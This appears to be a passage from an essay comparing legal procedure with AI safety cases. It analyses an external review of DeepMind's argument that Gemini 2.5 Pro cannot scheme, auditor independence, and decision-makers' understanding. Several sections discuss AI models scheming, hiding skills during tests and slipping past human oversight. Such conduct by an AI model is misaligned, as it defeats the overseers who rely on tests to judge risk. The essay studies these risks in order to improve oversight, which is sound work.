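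Joshua Clymer, first author on *Safety Cases*, expects safety cases to be useful mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. For example, a developer who has to argue that a model is safe must consider that it might have a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear among millions of users. Thinking about this possibility led Clymer to conclude that developers may need to use varied models that don't all share the same fault. Clymer still prefers risk reports for the near future, because they take less work and are easier to win political support for.

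Both could be right. Having to justify every step can expose a gap in the reasoning, while wanting a particular conclusion can keep the writer from collecting evidence against it. The first effect is probably stronger when the writer is free to conclude that the model is unsafe. That is more likely early in development, before the company has announced a release date.

A new name is unlikely to change much by itself. A reader of the version on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubted that calling a document a risk report would make its authors say more about extreme dangers. Risk reports can also omit risks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a commentary on LessWrong, complained that some were conspicuously missing from Anthropic's first Risk Report, a 104-page document, and proposed adding a section called "Risks Not Considered". Haddon-Cave had found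 similar problems with length and omissions in safety cases.

### What experiments show about opponents

Adversarial legal systems counter one-sided argument by giving each side an advocate and letting an independent judge or jury decide. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral official investigates for both sides. In the 1970s, the psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the law professor Laurens Walker compared the two approaches in the laboratory.

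*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972) describes an experiment that led some participants to expect that a defendant had broken the law. This expectation had less effect on the verdict when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one person presented all of it. The result is encouraging for review by opponents, because a reviewer who has worked with a developer for years may have a similar expectation about its next model.

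*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973) describes an experiment in which law students played lawyers who could pay to learn more facts about a case. Those who represented one side searched harder than neutral investigators did if the first facts they received were unfavourable to their side. As a result, the evidence that reached the fact-finder made the weaker side's position look better than the full set of facts would have.

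An opponent of Wren's release would probably also search hardest when the early results looked good. That is useful, because missing a danger may do much more harm than investigating a false alarm. But a determined opponent will produce a list of objections to almost any model, safe or not, so the list's existence is only weak evidence of danger. Someone has to judge the objections themselves.

A later experiment suggests that opponents are most useful when they have some idea what to look for. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000), participants tried to uncover a fact that one party wanted to hide. Adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had a hint of the fact, while inquisitorial questioning did better when only the party hiding it knew. An opponent who has seen only an AI developer's published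 documents is therefore poorly placed to uncover anything the developer wants to hide.

These studies used simplified disputes and mostly student participants, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to teams of engineers who spend months on a technical argument.

### Six reviewers against one safety case

The fullest public example of such opposition in AI is the April 2026 review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months of work. They used Assurance 2.0 and, following Leveson's advice, set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

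DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most capable humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The stealth requirement depends on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

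The reviewers had trouble working out what the top claim meant. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might mean use by DeepMind or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In the text, the model was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but in the diagram it "could not" cause it. It was also unclear whether the safety case had supported a decision to deploy the model or was only research.

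They also found missing warrants. DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims without arguing that it was sufficient, and had not argued that each set of subclaims was complete. The reviewers thought it unsafe to rely on the absence of only one ability, since a model's surroundings might supply the missing one. For example, a model with little awareness of its situation could find the relevant facts in its instructions. They recommended that DeepMind argue that both abilities were absent.

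The comparison with employees depended on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and emphasized two. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past the ordinary checks without anyone needing to be unusually stealthy.

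The CrowdStrike example refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they are weaker evidence against a narrower claim that people cannot do such harm deliberately and in secret. The reviewers also mention a closer parallel, the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders hid enormous bets from his managers.

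### The three counter-cases

The reviewers then built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case is like an undercutting defeater, but with its own claims and evidence. It doesn't have to show that the model will cause harm.

| Counter-case | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| The tests cannot support the conclusion. | The model might have held back. The tests overlap and cover too little. They examine the model mostly by itself, not with the tools it would have in use. |
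| DeepMind relies too much on human oversight. | DeepMind does not say who would check the model's work or who could stop it. AI works faster than people can review, many copies can make the same mistake, and tired or trusting reviewers miss things. |
| DeepMind offers evidence only about the product. | Nothing shows that the company controls changes to the model, protects its test software from tampering, or would resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight. |

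The first counter-case contains six separate arguments, and the reviewers consider any one of them enough if it is strong. One is that systems capable of severe harm usually need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone. By rule of thumb, it would take about three billion test runs without a failure. This argument would defeat any safety case that relied on behavioural tests, so it isn't specific to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The arguments about overlap and coverage are more useful to DeepMind because it can fix the problems they identify. For example, nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

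Two of the reviewers also weighed the evidence. They published verbal grades instead of likelihood ratios, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests were not independent. The evidence gave "moderate" support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the two abilities in DeepMind's tests. It gave only "weak" support to the broad claim that the model lacks the abilities in the form that would matter in real use. A decision to deploy the model depends on the broad claim. The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but said its outputs were "not directly useful".

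### How much the review added

Bias can affect how people treat doubts about their argument, as well as whether they notice them. The reviewers' final list contains 20 defeaters, and they note that DeepMind had already published ten of them. DeepMind's researchers had called these ten doubts important but said the safety case would still hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

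The other ten defeaters are evidence that outsiders can add something, but the review can't show that its elaborate method was necessary. Many of the problems were already obvious to the six reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, when they first read the safety case individually. The later analysis left out a few points from that first reading, such as the objection that a model may have an ability only partially. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of it. A company with less than four person-months available for a review could start by asking several experienced people to read the safety case separately.

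The review also had no judge to hear both sides and decide which objections succeeded, although DeepMind could comment on a draft. The reviewers had deliberately looked for reasons to reject the safety case, so any bias they had would be in the opposite direction to DeepMind's. They describe their work as the first response in what could become a longer exchange.

### Access and legal disclosure

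The six worked mainly from DeepMind's published paper, safety framework and model description. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started. They did not see any internal hazard list, system description or failure analysis, and did not know whether these existed. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be in what DeepMind published rather than in what it did.

Opponents in court have much stronger rights. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before the trial, within limits set by the cost and importance of the case. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, prosecutors have had to give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to hand over evidence that its model is dangerous, whether or not the reviewer knew to ask for it.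 This would also help with the problem in Block and colleagues' experiment by giving the opponent the hint they need for adversarial questioning.

Courts can protect trade secrets by limiting who may see them. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggest something similar. They say a developer should at least disclose that confidential evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. They also suggest that developers state which parts of the argument are most uncertain and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. For Wren, a duty of disclosure would cover the other four versions of the test.

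### Who chooses the auditor?

METR has closer contact with the developer when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. It reviewed the pilot report in October 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It has seen material that the public has not, so it can notice problems that DeepMind's reviewers could not. But it depends on Anthropic's continued cooperation. Anthropic also had a veto over METR's later review of the company's section on misalignment, a power that a litigant in court does not have over the other side's argument.

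Outside audits may soon become more common. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

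The Nimrod safety case shows that an independent adviser may contribute little. QinetiQ was a separate company with a duty to check BAE's work, but Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". Its formal separation from BAE gave it no reason to look for problems.

One reason auditors can be lenient is that the companies they audit pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements.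 The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

AI audits would be harder to check this way, because repeating an evaluation takes much more judgment than measuring smoke. A regulator could still assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

Greenblatt would go further and have outsiders compile the risk report, with the same access as employees but outside the company's chain of command. They would also comment publicly on anything the company removed before publication, and the company could reply to their criticisms. He suggests the outsiders might promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. He is not certain that, at companies with strong safety teams, outsiders would do much better than employees. One advantage is that the public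 would know who the outsiders were and could criticize a company that refused to let a particular group in.

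## Where a safety decision differs from a trial

The work of Wren's reviewers would differ from a trial even if they had a determined opponent, full disclosure and an auditor whom the developer doesn't pay. A court usually decides whether one past event happened, while Wren's reviewers have to predict what a model will do for a great many strangers over the coming months. This and several other differences affect which legal ideas are worth borrowing.

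### Past events and future ones

The trial had to decide whether Umilian had killed Jedrusik, and nothing that happened afterwards could change the answer. The claim that Wren gives novices no material help concerns people who have not used it yet and who may use it with tools that nobody has built, so even complete knowledge of the tests would not settle it. The number of uses also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

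Courts also make forecasts when they decide whether someone is dangerous enough to commit to hospital. And much of a safety case concerns present facts, such as whether Wren has a certain skill today. Likelihood ratios work as well for those facts as for guilt. To forecast harm from that skill, reviewers also need to estimate who will use Wren, how often and for what.

Unlike a court, people who decide about the future can still change the outcome. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a train that stops when something fails, so the failure causes delay but kills nobody. They recommend preparing for failure this way when a technology is new and some failures are acceptable, but not when the harm would be irreversible.

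### Charges and hazards

The law specifies what a prosecutor has to prove, such as Schum's four elements of murder, but safety engineers have to discover the ways a system can cause harm because no statute lists them.

Engineers are more likely to go wrong in setting safety requirements than in checking that the finished product meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace all such accidents to faults in the requirements, which may arise because engineers missed a hazard. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt with the danger from a fault in a single sensor. A reviewer could check every link in Wren's chart and still approve a dangerous model if the developer had left a hazard out of the top layers.

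A regulator could supply the missing list. Nuclear engineers design plants to withstand specified "design basis" events, such as the largest credible tsunami, so an applicant has something as definite to prove as a prosecutor does. But someone has to judge what is credible, and the tsunami that struck the Fukushima plant in 2011 was much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a good list to be even harder to write for AI, because people use general-purpose models in so many settings.

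### Verdicts that have to change

A verdict is supposed to end a dispute, but a safety judgment about Wren goes out of date when the developer updates the model or someone builds a better agent around it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for AI have become too much like verdicts. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers tend to build a model first, look for dangerous behaviour, and argue that the model is safe to release because they found none. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but their confidence comes mainly from decisions they made throughout the design rather than from test aircraft not crashing.

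Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. To avoid this, they want developers to identify hazards early, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. Their example is a model that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer can't remove every relevant fact from the enormous training dataset, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what is left. They set out the argument in GSN, with separate branches for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

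Feakins and colleagues also recommend a British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. By contrast, a party that has met a standard of proof gains nothing by doing more. They suggest that the principle also helps with existential catastrophes, whose severity seems infinite. This is doubtful, because if the harm really were infinite, no effort to prevent it would be disproportionate, and the company could never stop reducing the risk.

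The comparison with aerospace is fair about timing, but it overstates how strong evidence from development currently is for AI, because developers can't yet predict well how a change in training will affect a model. Records from development still have an advantage over tests. A model that recognizes a test can hide a skill, but it can't change the record of which data the developer removed before training unless it can tamper with the company's files. Anthropic already uses details of the training to support one of its subclaims about severe misalignment.

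Constant revision is also a problem, because people need to know what they may do in the meantime. One solution is a verdict that expires. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, whose safety claim applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. After any change, the coding agent may propose code but may not add it to the product until the company has tested the new combination.

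### Excluded evidence and absent people

A judge can exclude relevant evidence that would prejudice jurors, confuse them or take too much time. A previous conviction, for instance, might lead a jury to punish the accused for the old crime. Safety reviewers have less reason to worry about prejudice, because refusing to release a model doesn't condemn anyone. If Wren's developer had overlooked dangerous transcripts before, the reviewers should know about it when they decide how far to trust its logs. Time and confusion are still problems, as the long documents in Haddon-Cave's inquiry showed, but reviewers can read the most important evidence first and keep the rest on file.

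A verdict mainly affects the two parties to the lawsuit, who are usually in court. Most people Wren might harm will never have heard of it. An opponent of the release can look for technical faults on their behalf, but has no special authority to say how much risk those people would accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefits. People don't treat all deaths alike. Bloomfield and Rushby report one judgment that being killed by a self-driving car is 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident caused by a human driver. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety considered such questions, and the safety regulator later published an account of how it decides which risks to allow. A criminal court has a similar source of authority because it applies laws passed by a legislature, but a developer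 that sets its own limit for Wren has no comparable source.

### Who decides, and what they have to understand

The legal scholar James Bradley Thayer wrote in 1898 that the law has no test of relevance of its own and relies on "logic and general experience". Jurors have enough experience to know what a bloody cloak might mean, but the same experience can mislead them about AI. A person who fails a hundred problems after months of coaching almost certainly can't solve them, but a model may fail because it refused the tasks or recognized the test.

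Choosing experts or executives instead of jurors doesn't guarantee that they will understand the argument. In their August 2026 paper describing RobotCorp, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that decision-makers should have to show that they understand it. Each would write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top claim is that the person understands enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company is considering that decision instead of another.

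For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to do things that courts don't ask of jurors: trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would follow if circumstances changed, raise objections, and say how to revise the account. They might have to defend the safety case without help from an AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has written.

No executive can master every part of a large safety case, so the method allows "warranted deference". The executive may rely on an expert for one part, but must know what that part contributes to the case and give reasons for trusting the expert. In practice, a chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive without technical knowledge could justify relying on this chain.

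A team of four spent 12 weeks trying out the method, with members playing the experts and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team began with Google DeepMind's argument about scheming but found it inadequate, partly because it relied on Google's own oversight. They added other controls, such as physical limits on the robots that no software could override. They also changed the question, so that RobotCorp would first decide whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence, and decide on deployment later. A jury with weak evidence can't change the question, because it has to give a verdict on the charge before it.

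RobotCorp's top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm meant any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. The team divided the total among three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
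| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The parts add up to the numeric target, but nobody had derived the target itself. The team listed this gap as a defeater, "No derivation of the numeric target", rated it moderate and left it open. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every quarter, it would accept a risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year, and the people working beside the robots might not agree to that. Setting the threshold by how bad each kind of error would be would at least have made the team say how much worse a death was than doing without the agent.

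The exercise shows that people can write such statements, but not that the statements lead to better decisions. The team designed tests of understanding that nobody took, and there was no evidence yet that the new controls worked. One result is still useful: writing the statements made team members admit that they didn't fully understand a safety case they had helped to write, and an executive who has read only a summary probably understands less.

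### Licensing hearings for nuclear plants

Some legal proceedings are closer to a safety decision than a criminal trial is. When a company applies for a nuclear reactor licence in the United States, outsiders can challenge the application. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a challenge for hearing, it goes before what the NRC describes as "independent legal and technical judges". The question is whether the reactor will be safe, the applicant has the burden of proof, and some of the judges have technical training.

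The main complaint about contested hearings is delay. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the process formalistic, lengthy and costly, and says that parties have sometimes fought at length over issues with little effect on safety. The NRC acknowledged in March that past hearings had run well beyond the 12 to 18 months that a presidential order now allows for licensing.

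Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes the reform the NRC completed in October. Most hearings should now take about a year, and the simplest about six months. A hearing will begin as soon as practicable after the NRC admits a challenge, while its staff are still reviewing the application. The licensing standards stay the same. Starting early saves months, but objectors may have to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions.

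American law also requires a hearing for each new reactor even when nobody objects. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reports that these hearings traditionally followed the staff's technical review and served to confirm that the review was adequate, which sounds much like paper safety. In June the NRC moved them to an early stage. The public can now comment while the plans are easier to change, but the hearing can no longer be used to check the staff's finished review.

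Even the faster hearings would be too slow for individual AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest model for less than three months before Fable 5.2 came out, and a six-month hearing would have taken more than twice that long. Instead, a regulator could hold full hearings on a developer's tests and safeguards, then have a few experts check whether each new model falls within what the hearings covered.

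Nuclear regulators are moving towards a similar division of labour. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC's standing committee of independent experts will now concentrate on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. However, frontier AI models are often new in the respects that matter most for safety, and if every model needed the full process for that reason, the shortcut would save no time.

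### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, proposed in 1967 that an institution should be set up to settle the scientific questions behind public controversies. Journalists later called it the "science court". Scientists on opposite sides would argue before judges who had scientific training but no stake in the dispute, and in a later version they could cross-examine each other. The judges would publish their findings and leave policy to others. For example, they might decide how many cancers a dose of radiation would cause, but not how many were acceptable in exchange for electricity.

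Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, recounts that a task force under President Ford developed the plan in 1976, and that 28 leading scientific organizations soon supported a trial of it. Critics attacked almost every part:

- The court could not separate facts from values, because choosing which questions to ask already involves a judgment about what matters.
- Anyone who knew enough to judge a dispute would already have an opinion about it.
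- Advocates would try to win instead of looking for the truth.
- The court's findings would have too much authority and would discourage dissent.

These objections damaged the proposal, but politics did at least as much to stop it, and the full-scale trial never took place. President Carter's administration let the plan lapse after taking office in 1977. The governor of Minnesota then suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on how to run it.

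Mazur (1993), who helped design the plan, looks back on it in *The Science Court*. Mazur and Kantrowitz ran several small versions at universities and had no serious trouble separating facts from policy. In one, Mazur asked two scientists who believed power lines were a health hazard to list their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were too vague to test, so the scientists rewrote them, and the opponents found the new list much better. The two sides had been involved in the controversy for three years with almost no direct contact.

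Mazur found that opponents in these exercises disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought. They could not settle the remaining disagreements, usually because nobody had the necessary data. Mazur concluded that the court probably didn't need judges, and that a referee could instead help the sides list what they agreed and disagreed about. The evidence for this is weak, because supporters of the idea ran the exercises and Mazur ended the one on power lines after a single revision. The exercises suggest that such lists are practical, but not that they improve policy.

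A list of agreed and disputed facts would have helped the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, who struggled even to work out what its top claim meant. Doing without a judge is harder to recommend, because someone has to apply the burden of proof when data are missing.

Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. A company that can release a model without anyone's permission is already on the winning side, so it would have little reason to join a science court unless taking part were a condition of release.

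### Which borrowed ideas survive

Despite these differences, ideas about how evidence supports a claim mostly still apply to safety decisions, but the rules courts need to end a dispute or treat an accused person fairly mostly do not.

| Borrowed idea | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the source of every item of evidence | Yes | A test report can be wrong whether the claim concerns the past or the future. |
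| Warrants and defeaters | Yes | Each step still needs a rule and a search for exceptions, though AI evaluation has few settled warrants and their backing goes out of date. |
| Likelihood ratios | Yes, for facts about the model | A forecast of harm also needs estimates of how people will use it. |
| Burden of proof | Yes | Someone has to lose when the necessary data don't exist. |
| Standard of proof | With changes | The threshold should depend on the harm, and the developer should go on reducing the risk where practicable. |
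| A contest between two sides | With changes | Someone with public authority has to act for the people who bear the risk. |
| A fixed list of things to prove | Only as a minimum | The most serious hazard may be missing from the list. |
| A final verdict | No | Approval should lapse when the model or its use changes significantly. |
| Excluding relevant evidence | Rarely | Reviewers can give weak evidence little weight instead. |
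| Common experience as a guide to the facts | No | Few people have experience of how AI models fail or hide what they can do. |
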